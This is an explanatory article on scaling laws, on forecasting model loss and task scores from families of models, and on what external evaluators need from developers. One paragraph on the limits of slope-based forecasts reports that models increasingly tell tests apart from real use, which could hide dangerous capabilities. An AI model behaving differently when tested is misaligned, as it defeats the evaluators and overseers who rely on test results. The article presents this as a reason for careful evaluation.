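# Forecasting AI capability and risk from model families: scaling analysis by external evaluators

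## Model families, scaling laws and external evaluators

Language models are computer programs that learn to predict text, and developers build them in many sizes. Larger models trained on more text generally predict better, and the improvement follows a regular enough curve that researchers can train a few small models, plot the results and estimate how a much larger one will do. This practice, called scaling analysis, helps companies plan expensive training runs. It also interests anyone who wants to forecast what the next model might be able to do, including dangerous things such as helping a novice work towards a biological weapon. Scaling analysis requires a family of related models with known differences. Companies own most of the important families, and external evaluators often see only one model from a family.

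### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

A model consists mostly of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts little by little. Their count, N, is the usual measure of a model's size. The training text reaches the model as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones, and D stands for the number of tokens in training. Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that the whole training run takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For a standard language model the three quantities obey a simple approximation:

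C ≈ 6 × N × D

The six in 6ND is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Predicting the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four. Chinchilla, a model from the AI company DeepMind described in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12), or about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues also counted the operations layer by layer for six models of between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and the exact count was always within 10% of 6ND.

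Some newer models, called mixtures of experts, use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so N in the formula counts only the active ones. Microsoft announced MAI-Base-2 in October 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active, and it trained on 50 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, some forty times Chinchilla's total.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over the passage. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a tenth would have a loss of 2.30. Perplexity, another common measure, is the exponential of the loss.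 Losses are comparable only on the same text. For example, Chinchilla's loss is 0.337 bits per byte on a collection of computer code and 1.111 on a collection of mathematics exercises.

Unlike loss, a task score measures performance on a particular benchmark, such as the share of exam questions a model gets right. Chinchilla answered 67.5% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers dozens of school and professional subjects. Loss summarises how well a model predicts all kinds of text, so anyone worried about a particular skill needs a score for that skill.

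A checkpoint is a copy of a model that developers save part-way through training. Post-training is the further training they give a model once it can predict text well, for instance to make it follow instructions, decline certain requests or write better code. It makes up a growing share of the work of developing a model. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, including letting a model use more compute on each answer. More compute in the initial training still helps, but a 6ND estimate covers only that stage.

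### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss, or some other score, to parameters, data or compute. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens, and proposed this one:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of training. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. Nobody can foresee every next word of a text, so E is above zero, and no amount of compute removes it. The term A/N^α is the penalty for finite size, since a model with few parameters cannot represent everything about language. The term B/D^β is the penalty for finite training, since the model has seen a limited amount of text and made a limited number of adjustments. A and B set how large the penalties are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

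Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a later replication attempt, questions that fit, but the constants are good enough to show how the formula works. Doubling the parameters cuts the size penalty by about a fifth, and doubling the tokens cuts the training penalty by slightly less. Each further doubling cuts the remaining penalty by a similar share, so the absolute improvement shrinks.

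The formula also shows where a developer has used compute inefficiently. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher used about the same compute as Chinchilla but was a larger model trained on less text. The constants above give the following comparison.

| Model | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Size penalty | Training penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
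| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

DeepMind concluded from models of up to 16 billion parameters that Gopher had little to gain from its large size and a lot to gain from more training text. It then trained Chinchilla, a smaller model, to test this. Chinchilla beat Gopher on all 19 text collections in a standard set, and by more than seven percentage points on MMLU.

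If a developer keeps the ratio of training tokens to parameters (D/N) fixed as models grow, compute alone is usually enough to describe the trend in loss. Microsoft's formula for the models that led up to MAI-Base-2 has this form: L(C) = 0.696 + 0.428 × (C/10^22)^−0.177. The constant 0.696 corresponds to E, but it can't be compared with DeepMind's 1.69 because it applies to different test text.

### What people mean by a model family

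The usual definition of model families comes from *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023), a white paper on what researchers outside AI companies need. It defines them as "collections of related models that systematically differ among one or more dimensions", such as a group of models of different sizes that share a training procedure and a dataset. The word "systematically" matters because a difference in behaviour between two models is evidence about size if size is all that separates them. If they also differ in data and post-training, it could be evidence about any of the three.

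People use "model family" for at least four things. The strictest is a scaling ladder, a family that a developer trains to one recipe at increasing compute budgets in order to measure trends. Microsoft built one while developing MAI-Base-2, with five smaller models of roughly 0.7 to 7 billion active parameters, all trained at 625 tokens per active parameter. In *Universal scaling law*, Bu, Han and colleagues (2026) used it to test how far such a ladder can extrapolate. They combined Microsoft's formula for the final loss with the typical shape of the loss curve during training, and forecast MAI-Base-2's loss across a gap of about 130 times in compute. They fitted only the first 3 of MAI-Base-2's 95 available checkpoints, and the forecast missed the others by 0.34% on average and 0.68% at worst. That error is small for such a long extrapolation, even though this was a backtest, meaning a forecast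 of existing results that were left out of the fit, and Bu and colleagues did not derive the final-loss formula themselves.

The checkpoints of a single run also form a family, differing only in the number of training tokens. (Bucknall and Trager list them separately, as training snapshots.) *SwaFlow* (2026), an open release of experimental language models, includes 386 checkpoints, most of them 40 billion tokens apart. Checkpoints require no extra training, but they are a poor substitute for a ladder. Developers gradually shrink the parameter updates towards the end of a run, and the model improves as they do. A checkpoint from the middle of a long run was saved before this stage, so its loss is higher than that of a model whose whole schedule was planned for that amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues traced the field's earlier, mistaken advice to grow models much faster than their training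 data partly to treating the two as equivalent.

Other families share one pre-trained model and vary the post-training. *SwaFlow*'s final model, for example, comes both with and without instruction training. Companies also do this for products. Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026) describes taking a model that the company had post-trained for programming and training it further for spreadsheets. Comparing such models isolates the effect of the later training, but it doesn't show what a larger model would do.

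"Model family" can also mean a commercial line of small and large models under one brand. Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine*, which announced seven new models in June 2026, calls them a family. Buyers choose among such models by price, speed and purpose, and companies need not train them alike. The models included under one name can also change. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI's GPT-3 was originally eight models, which differed in training data and fine-tuning and ranged over three orders of magnitude in size. It adds that at least fifty models could now go under that name. Commercial families can still be useful for forecasting, but only to someone who knows how their members differ. Bucknall and Trager cite researchers who excluded a comparison between GPT-3 and its instruction-following successor from an experiment because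 they could not establish whether instruction training was the only difference.

### Level and slope

One model's score gives a level. Scores from a family give a slope, the rate at which the score changes with size or compute.

Suppose that a company regards 50% on some test of dangerous skill as the point where it needs much stronger security, and that its newest model, at 10^25 FLOP, scores 30%. If its siblings at 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP scored 26% and 28%, the skill is rising by two points for every tenfold increase in compute, and the line is far off. If they scored 6% and 18%, the rise is twelve points per tenfold increase, and a model with a hundred times more compute would pass 50%. The newest model's score is identical in both cases. (Real task scores seldom rise in so straight a line, which is one reason to want more than two or three models.)

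A test of a finished model can only find a capability that already exists. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. By then training was over, and any theft or careless internal use would have involved a model that might have had that capability. Testing a ladder of smaller models provides information earlier. The largest of Microsoft's smaller models took less than 1% of the compute of MAI-Base-2, so a worrying trend among them could have appeared before most of the money was spent.

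Relying on slopes is open to two serious objections. First, some abilities seem to be absent in small models and present in large ones; Bucknall and Trager mention three-digit addition as a documented case. The smaller models all score near zero on such an ability, so a forecast from their flat slope would be falsely reassuring. Second, Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. If larger models do this more often than smaller ones, the measured slope will be too shallow among the larger models, where accuracy matters most. Testing a family of models solves neither problem, but it gives an evaluator a chance to notice them, for instance when a score that had been climbing steadily stops for no obvious reason.

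### External evaluators

An external evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that tests its models. Some are independent organisations, such as the American non-profit METR, some are government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, and many are university groups. They commonly access a company's best models through an online interface that accepts prompts and returns answers, which is enough to measure how well a model performs on many tests.

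Outsiders can estimate slopes from models that anyone may download, but releases differ in what they include. *Puro-2B* (2026) distinguishes open-weight releases, which supply the parameters without the exact training text or its order, from open-recipe releases, which supply enough to reconstruct the training. Open-recipe projects are excellent for controlled study, but most are small. DataDecide, a public suite that Bu and colleagues also analysed, covers 25 datasets and ten model sizes. Its largest models have about a billion parameters and were trained on about 100 tokens per parameter. By the 6ND formula, training one of them took about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, and MAI-Base-2 took about 40,000 times as much.

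Developers own the largest model families and hold the data that describe them: training compute, loss curves, the results of small trial runs and the scores of models that never go on sale. McKernon and colleagues observe that governments must rely on whatever developers volunteer, and they propose a compulsory national register of large models, partly because its data would support forecasts from scaling laws. To limit paperwork, however, they would require full details only for the most capable versions in each family, and just the names of most smaller versions. The register would therefore record the level each family has reached but omit much of the data needed to estimate how performance changes with scale.

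Developers volunteer some figures. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that leading companies all report perplexity and agree on limits that they would not cross until safety monitoring had caught up. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a log-perplexity (a loss) of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its newest models, and that Microsoft responded with 0.819 for its own model on the same test. To place these numbers on a scaling curve, an outsider also needs the compute behind each of them. Microsoft has been better placed than most outsiders to do this. *微软AI负责人* (凤凰网, 2026), relaying a Business Insider story, reports that the company had earlier compared its model with OpenAI's in private, using technical information it holds about OpenAI's models, and put its own training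 compute at a quarter of OpenAI's.

Bu and colleagues, who work at Meta, forecast the loss of MAI-Base-2, a Microsoft model, as outsiders. They needed only the loss curves and formula that Microsoft had disclosed, not access to the model, though they had to estimate the sizes of the smaller models. Forecasting skill at cyberattacks in the same way would also require running cyberattack tests on the small models, and an outsider needs the developer's permission to do that.

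## Experiments on models trained to the same recipe

Bu and colleagues found Microsoft's small models useful because the company had trained them all to the same recipe, meaning the same architecture, training text, tokenizer and training procedure. With the recipe fixed, any difference in loss must come from size, the amount of text or chance. Researchers can then run a proper experiment on scale by varying the number of parameters, tokens or both, fitting a formula to the losses and extrapolating.

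Experiments on models trained to the same recipe give the cleanest evidence about scale, and some forecasts based on them have been very accurate. But a formula that fits the small models well can be badly wrong about a large one. The risk of such an error depends heavily on which model sizes and amounts of training text the experiment covers.

### How developers use a ladder

Developers mostly use ladders to choose between recipes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the procedure. The developer trains a baseline recipe at each tier of the ladder, keeping the ratio of the models' width to their depth constant, and fits a curve with three constants:

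L(C) = aC^b + c

Here c is the floor, and b is negative, so loss falls as compute rises. The developer then makes one change to the recipe, trains the tiers again, and calculates how much compute the baseline would have needed to match each new loss. The developer includes a change in the final recipe only if it reliably saves compute across the tiers without making training unstable or harming results on other tests.

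A small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. On Microsoft's curve for the models that led up to MAI-Base-2, a model trained with 10^22 FLOP has a loss of 1.124. If a better recipe lowered that to 1.104, matching it with the old recipe would take 1.31 × 10^22 FLOP, so an improvement of less than 2% in loss is equivalent to 31% more compute. (Researchers call compute adjusted in this way effective compute.) Small errors in forecasting loss likewise become large errors in estimating compute. At 10^25 FLOP, where Microsoft's curve is much flatter, a loss forecast that is 2% too high leads to an error of a factor of 2.2 in the compute needed to reach that loss.

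Keeping the recipe fixed is also difficult, because a final run may use up a scarce source of good text and have to repeat it, while a small model trained on the same collection never runs out. The Beam developers therefore restrict the data for the smaller tiers so that those models run short of the same sources as the final run.

### Kaplan, Chinchilla and the refit

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, that loss falls smoothly as parameters, data and compute grow. They also advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on model size, so that ten times the compute would train a model about 5.5 times larger on 1.8 times as much text. As a result, several large models of the next two years, including GPT-3 and Gopher, were trained on too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues then found that model size and training text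 should grow at the same rate, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement partly to the learning-rate schedule (the plan for shrinking a model's updates during training), but they did not show that the schedule changes the best split of compute between model size and data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes later work that traced the disagreement to other choices: which parameters to count, how long to warm up the learning rate at the start of training, and whether to retune the training settings at each model size. All of these affect small models most. For example, a warm-up of fixed length is a much larger share of a short run than of a long one.

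In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered DeepMind's results from a published chart and fitted the Chinchilla formula again. They got quite different constants from the original ones, which matched the recovered data poorly. The original margins of error were also implausibly narrow, because the software that searched for the best constants had stopped too early.

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
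|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

The two sets of constants can be compared by the best model each gives for a fixed compute budget. At the best split, moving a little compute from size to data no longer helps, which happens when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. For Chinchilla's compute, the original constants give a model of 32 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens, less than half the size of the model DeepMind built. The refitted constants give 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, which is almost exactly Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues' two other methods also gave a model of roughly that size, so the refit supports their practical advice even though it corrects their formula.

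### What each design can identify

An experiment can recover all five constants in the formula L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β only if it includes the right combinations of N and D.

Suppose that every model reads the same amount of text and only the number of parameters varies. The penalty for finite training is then the same for all of them, and it merges with E:

L(N) = (E + B/D^β) + A/N^α

A fit returns A, α and a single number for everything inside the brackets. That is enough to forecast a larger model trained on the same amount of text. The number in brackets looks like the lowest loss that any model could reach, but more text would lower it. With Hoffmann's constants and the 300 billion tokens that Gopher read, it comes to 1.941. The same constants give Chinchilla a loss of 1.937. In other words, more text took a model of 70 billion parameters slightly below what an infinitely large model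 could achieve on Gopher's share. (Checkpoints from a single run have the opposite limitation, since they vary D alone and their apparent floor contains A/N^α.)

Many ladders raise parameters and tokens together, with D = rN for some fixed ratio r. The formula then becomes:

L(N) = E + A/N^α + (B/r^β)/N^β

Both penalties now shrink as N grows. If α and β are close, as they usually are, the sum looks like a single power law and ordinary noise hides the difference. Even perfect measurements would not show which exponent belongs to size and which to data. For example, suppose we swap the exponents in Hoffmann's formula, so that size has 0.28 and data has 0.34, and change A to 177.5 and B to 1,125. On a ladder with 20 tokens per parameter, the original and swapped formulas give the same loss for every model, apart from rounding. But for a model with 7 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens,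 which is far off the ladder, the original formula gives 1.96 and the swapped one gives 2.04.

Microsoft's formula has this limitation because its models all had the same ratio of tokens to parameters. Compute therefore grew with the square of N, so the exponent of 0.177 on compute corresponds to about 0.35 on N, which is a blend of α and β. Bu and colleagues could still use the formula because MAI-Base-2 kept the same ratio. The formula would be inaccurate for a small model that Microsoft trained for much longer to reduce the cost of running it.

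Separating the exponents requires some models that are too large for their training text and some that are too small. Researchers usually obtain them with an IsoFLOP design, in which they train a series of models, each with the same compute budget, from a small model on a lot of text to a large model on little. As N rises along the series, the size penalty falls and the training penalty grows, so the loss falls and then rises, with a different exponent shaping each side of the curve. Repeating the series at several budgets shows how the minimum moves and helps to estimate E.

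A popular shortcut is to fit a parabola to each valley and treat its lowest point as the best model size. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, showed that this gives biased answers even on noise-free artificial data, because a parabola is symmetrical and the valley is lopsided if α and β differ. From the published data for Meta's Llama 3, they concluded that the shortcut would have made the model too small and wasted about $1.4 million of compute. Fitting the whole formula avoids this particular bias.

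### Fits that agree on small models and disagree on large ones

Even a well-designed experiment leaves room for several formulas. The two sets of Chinchilla constants show how this affects a forecast.

| Parameters | Tokens | Loss, Hoffmann's constants | Loss, Besiroglu's constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.58 | 2.53 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
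| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |

The formulas differ by at most 2% in the first two rows, which lie within the range of sizes and token counts that DeepMind tested. The gap is 0.037 at Chinchilla's size and 0.072 with ten times as many parameters and tokens, and it keeps growing towards 0.127, the difference between the two values of E. The refit has a higher floor and penalties that shrink faster, which over a limited range gives predictions similar to those from a lower floor and penalties that shrink more slowly.

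The two sets of constants give very different forecasts of when a model will reach a certain loss. Hoffmann's constants predict a loss of 1.81 for the model in the last row, which would take about 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about two and a half times the compute of MAI-Base-2. No amount of compute would reach that loss under Besiroglu's constants, because the irreducible loss E alone is 1.82.

One of these fits was simply mistaken, but Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) found in *Ambiguous Fits* that better software is only part of the answer. The standard procedure starts from a grid of guesses (4,500 of them in Hoffmann's version), improves each guess step by step, and keeps the constants that match the data best. Mlodozeniec and Frei applied a similar procedure to four real ladders, then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. They extended all of the resulting curves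 to 300 times the compute of each ladder's largest model. Depending on the curve, the compute needed to reach a given loss varied by a factor of 14 on one ladder, 146 on another, and somewhere in between on the remaining two.

Some of that spread came from imperfect searching. But on an artificial ladder, where they could prove that two fits were both within 1% of the best possible match, the forecasts still differed by a factor of about 75. They recommend reporting the whole range of forecasts from near-equal fits instead of a single curve. For a formula with three constants, their program finds each end of that range in under a minute. Finding the exact range for the five-constant formula would have taken too much computation, so the true ranges on the four real ladders could be wider than the ones they found.

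These results mean that a close match to the small models is weak evidence that the forecast for a large one will be right, though they don't contradict the accurate forecast for MAI-Base-2. An evaluator who receives only a fitted curve from a developer can't tell how many other curves would have fit equally well. To find out, the evaluator needs the size, token count and loss of each model used to fit the curve.

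### Lessons from a thousand scaling laws

Outsiders seldom get to choose which models are trained, so they have to work with the ones that exist. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, studied how best to use them. They gathered losses for 485 published models in more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws. All of their tests were backtests, in which they set aside the largest model in a family, fitted the formula to some of the others, and compared the forecast with the large model's actual loss late in training.

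The best forecasts typically missed by about 4%, while assuming that the largest model would only match the best smaller one gave an average error of 18%. Choshen and colleagues consider 4% close to the useful limit, because runs that are identical except for the random seed, which sets the starting values of the parameters, can differ by up to 3.5%. They also found that published changes to training methods usually made a difference of at least 4%.

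That standard suits a developer choosing between recipes, but it is too loose for forecasting what a model can do. Hoffmann's formula puts Gopher and Chinchilla less than 3% apart in loss, despite the gap in their MMLU scores, so an outsider with a 4% error in predicted loss could not have told which model would be better.

Choshen and colleagues also tested several ways of getting more from limited data:

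- **Checkpoints.** Fitting to the losses recorded throughout each run, and not just at the end, greatly improved the forecasts. The earliest part of training is erratic and best left out. For some families, including OPT and Pythia, dropping the first 10 billion tokens cut the error from over 15% to between 4% and 10%.
- **Seeds.** One unlucky run can spoil a fit. Pythia's model with 2.8 billion parameters did so, and checking the fit against the other small models failed to expose it. The remedy is to train more models, preferably of different sizes, since repeating one size with new seeds provides less information. Five models are a safe minimum.
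- **Nearby sizes.** Models close in size to the target generally gave better forecasts, but the effect was weak and uneven. The four smallest models in the GPT-3, Gopher and OPT families were enough for errors below 10%.
- **Borrowing.** An outsider with only one model from a family can take A and α from another family and estimate the remaining constants from that model's checkpoints. This predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model from a 1-billion one to within 1%. It failed badly for OPT, where forecasts for the 175-billion-parameter model were off by 37% when they started from 8.7 billion parameters and by 15% when they started from 30 billion.

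Borrowing is attractive to external evaluators because companies often disclose so little, but they could not have told from the single model that OPT would behave so differently from OLMo. A safer option is to watch the large model itself, since its final loss becomes fairly predictable about 30% of the way through training. Choshen and colleagues ask developers to publish losses and test results for several checkpoints of their large models, even if they keep the models private.

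### Ladders that anyone can use

Several groups have released families of models, along with the details needed to analyse them. The families differ in design, so they suit different purposes.

Pythia, released in 2023, has eight main sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All were trained on the same tokens, about 300 billion, in the same order, so the models differ almost only in N. A fit to the finished models therefore can't separate E from the training penalty. The checkpoints add some variation in D, but most were saved before the learning-rate schedule ended. Pythia's training text, the Pile, is no longer officially available because of copyright.

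The DataDecide suite uses the architecture of OLMo, a series of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Li and Liu (2026), in *Meta Models*, count 14 sizes in the full suite, the smallest with 4 million parameters. The ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed, so the final losses can't separate the effect of model size from that of token count. The suite is better for comparing its different collections of training text. In Li and Liu's analysis, model size explained 97.6% of the variation in loss, and the choice of text explained nearly all of the variation among models of the same size.

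Two other suites have the off-diagonal models that both of these lack. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) comes with 255 models trained on three collections of text, with compute budgets between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP. Delphi, from Marin, a community that develops language models in public, extends to much larger budgets.

| Suite | Design | Largest training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Same text, size varies | about 2 × 10^22 |
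| DataDecide | 100 tokens per parameter | about 6 × 10^20 |
| *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* | Fixed budgets, size and text vary | 10^20 |
| Delphi | Fixed budgets, plus larger models for testing | 10^23 |

Delphi begins with a rule that turns a compute budget into a complete training plan, including the model's shape and learning rate. Marin used the rule to train many models at a series of budgets, starting at 3 × 10^18 FLOP. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* documents one of them, which has 6.7 billion parameters and only about one training token per parameter. Lopsided models like this one make it possible to estimate the scaling exponents for model size and data separately.

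Marin kept the larger models, at 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, out of the fit in order to test its forecasts. The biggest, described in Marin's *About Delphi*, has 25 billion parameters and read 628 billion tokens. Marin registered a forecast of its final loss in advance, based on models with at most about a three-hundredth of its compute, and the result was within 0.2%. This is stronger evidence than a backtest, because nobody could have adjusted the method to suit the answer. The suite also helps with the problem of chance. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, used Delphi models at twelve budgets, with three seeds for each budget except the largest. (They were forecasting task scores, which is harder than forecasting loss.)

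Marin's next forecast has been less accurate so far. The community is training a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and has published a scaling law based on four smaller runs. Li and Liu compared it with their own forecast, which they froze on 25 August 2026 after seeing the first 4% of the run. By late September, when the run was about 15% complete, Marin's law had missed the 14 new loss measurements by 0.058 on average, and Li and Liu's forecast by 0.022. Without the first 4% of the run, their method would have missed by 0.079. At least this early in training, their forecast was evidently more accurate because it used part of the real loss curve, not because they analysed the small runs better.

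MAI-Base-2 used about 240 times as much compute as Delphi's largest model. An outsider extending Delphi's curve to the size of today's large commercial models would have to extrapolate nearly as far as Mlodozeniec and Frei did when they found such wide disagreement, and Delphi was one of their four ladders. The forecast would also apply only to a model built with Delphi's recipe, and companies may use a different one.

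### Practical traps

**Learning-rate schedules.** Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to very small models, of 4 to 34 million parameters, and tested them on larger ones. Using runs in which the learning rate had properly decayed cut the squared error of the forecasts by 98%. Choshen and colleagues succeeded with unfinished checkpoints, but they accepted errors of around 4%. At that level of precision, having many more measurements can outweigh a small bias in each. A finer forecast requires knowing every model's schedule and whether it had finished. This is easier with Delphi's recipe, in which the learning rate rises during the first 10% of training, stays level, and falls only in the last 20%.

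**Embedding parameters.** A language model has a table of numbers, called the embedding, that turns tokens into a form it can process, and often a second table that turns the result back into tokens. Their size depends on the vocabulary, so they make up a larger share of small models. The two tables hold about 13% of the parameters in the 6.7-billion-parameter Delphi model and under 6% in the largest one. An analyst who counts them for some models and not for others will distort the slope. Lourie and colleagues tried six ways of counting parameters and obtained a reasonable scaling law from each, so for forecasting loss, using the same method throughout seems to matter more than which method is used.

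**Tuning.** Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer's survey of scaling-law research, *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), found that researchers differ in the equations they fit, how they train models and how they search for constants, and that any of these can change the conclusion. Lourie and colleagues cite the survey as evidence that laws based on models below about 100 million parameters are unreliable, but they argue that poor tuning is the cause. They tried different numbers of training settings, such as learning rates, at each size. No scaling law was visible with 4 settings. It was clear but imprecise with 64, and accurate only with 256. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings than large ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If a developer tunes its small models carelessly, they will look worse than they should,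 and the benefit of scale will look larger than it is.

**Tokenizers.** Loss is an average per token, and models divide text into tokens differently. If two models both have a loss of 1.94 nats per token on the same passage, but one's tokens average 4 bytes and the other's average 4.5, the second model is better because it covers the same text with fewer predictions. Converting the loss to bits and dividing by the average bytes per token gives 0.70 bits per byte for the first model and 0.62 for the second. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) instead compares models word by word, splitting the text at spaces and combining the probabilities of the tokens in each word. An outsider can make either comparison only with access to the probabilities or to a loss that the developer has measured on known text.

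When models span a narrow range of sizes, almost any smooth curve will fit, and the floor is especially hard to estimate because none of the models comes near it. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, an online tool based on further training of Delphi models, lets users remove the largest of the small models from the fit and see the forecasts for 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP get worse. If they keep removing models, the fit eventually collapses.

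## Predicting task scores from smaller models in a family

Marin forecast the loss of its largest Delphi model to within 0.2%, but the scores of Delphi models on tasks are much less regular. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, every Delphi model below 10^22 FLOP gets between 0.5% and 2% of the answers right, while the model at 10^23 FLOP gets 25.9%. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a standard curve to the scores of the models up to 10^22 FLOP and extended it to ten times as much compute, which gave a forecast 12 percentage points too low.

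Researchers have forecast task scores to within a few points when the smaller models already did clearly better than guessing and the target model was not too much larger. Without those conditions, forecasts have missed by tens of points. Much of the recent work therefore tries to get useful information from models that nearly always fail.

### From compute to score in one step

A score can't fall below zero or rise above 100%, so a straight line eventually gives nonsense. The most common alternative is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts flat, climbs and levels off:

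S(C) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × log₁₀ C))

S is the share of correct answers, a sets where the climb happens and b sets how steep it is. Taking the logit of the score, which is ln(S / (1 − S)), turns the curve into a straight line:

logit(S) = a + b × log₁₀ C

The analyst converts each small model's score into a logit, fits a line against the logarithm of compute, extends it to the large model's compute and converts the result back into a score. Each tenfold increase in compute adds b, the slope of the line, to the logit. If b is 1, that increase raises a score of 1% to 2.7%, but a score of 38% to 62%. Steady progress in logits can therefore look like a sudden jump on a chart of ordinary scores.

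Multiple-choice tests need a correction for guessing. A model that guesses among four options scores 25%, so the analyst subtracts 25 points and divides the result by the remaining 75. A raw score of 40% becomes 20%.

The sigmoid is not the only formula available. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, used one that resembles a scaling law for loss:

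−ln(S) = A / C^α

This also gives an S-shaped curve, but one that approaches 100% more slowly. Krajewski and colleagues at Apple ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They fitted the formula to models trained with at most 6 × 10^21 FLOP and forecast the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The forecasts were off by about two points on average, and by 5.6 points on GSM8K, the worst case. Before fitting, they excluded every model that scored less than five points above guessing, because those scores were too noisy.

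### From compute to loss to score

A small model trained on a lot of text can use the same compute as a large model trained on little, though their abilities may differ. Instead of using compute alone, the two-step method predicts a loss from the number of parameters and training tokens, then predicts the task score from that loss.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, give a clear version. They begin with the task loss, which measures how much probability a model gives to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. One of their examples is a question about a dog that is trying to avoid a bath. The calculation covers only the words of the correct ending, in which the dog gets wet and runs off again. The first step fits the Chinchilla formula to this loss, and the second fits a sigmoid from task loss to accuracy:

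Accuracy = a / (1 + e^−k(L − L₀)) + b

Here b is the score from guessing, a + b is the maximum score, L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between them, and k sets the steepness and is negative because accuracy rises as loss falls. To make a forecast, the analyst puts the large model's parameter count and number of training tokens into the first formula, then puts the resulting loss into the second.

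Task loss usually improves steadily even while accuracy is stuck at the level of guessing, so small models provide a trend for the first step, which predicts loss. The second step, which converts loss to a score, is more fragile. If no small model has reached the rising part of the sigmoid, the data hardly constrain its position or steepness. The second step can also magnify errors from the first. Suppose that guessing gives 25%, the ceiling is 100% and the steepness parameter k is −20. In the steepest part of the curve, an error of 0.02 in the loss would shift the forecast score by about 7.5 points.

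### GPT-4, Llama 3 and the model ladder

The best-known early forecasts of this kind are in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It predicted GPT-4's success on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. For the HumanEval forecast, OpenAI averaged the logarithm of the pass rate over problems and fitted a power law in compute to that average.

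Later accounts of the programming forecast often omit its limits. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, based on the small models' results. The method works only if small models solve a problem at least occasionally, because the logarithm of a zero pass rate is undefined. OpenAI registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended, and they were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. Another test, Hindsight Neglect, measures whether a model can judge if a bet was wise when the outcome was misleading. Earlier models had done worse on this test as they grew, so extending the trend would have predicted failure, but GPT-4 reversed it.

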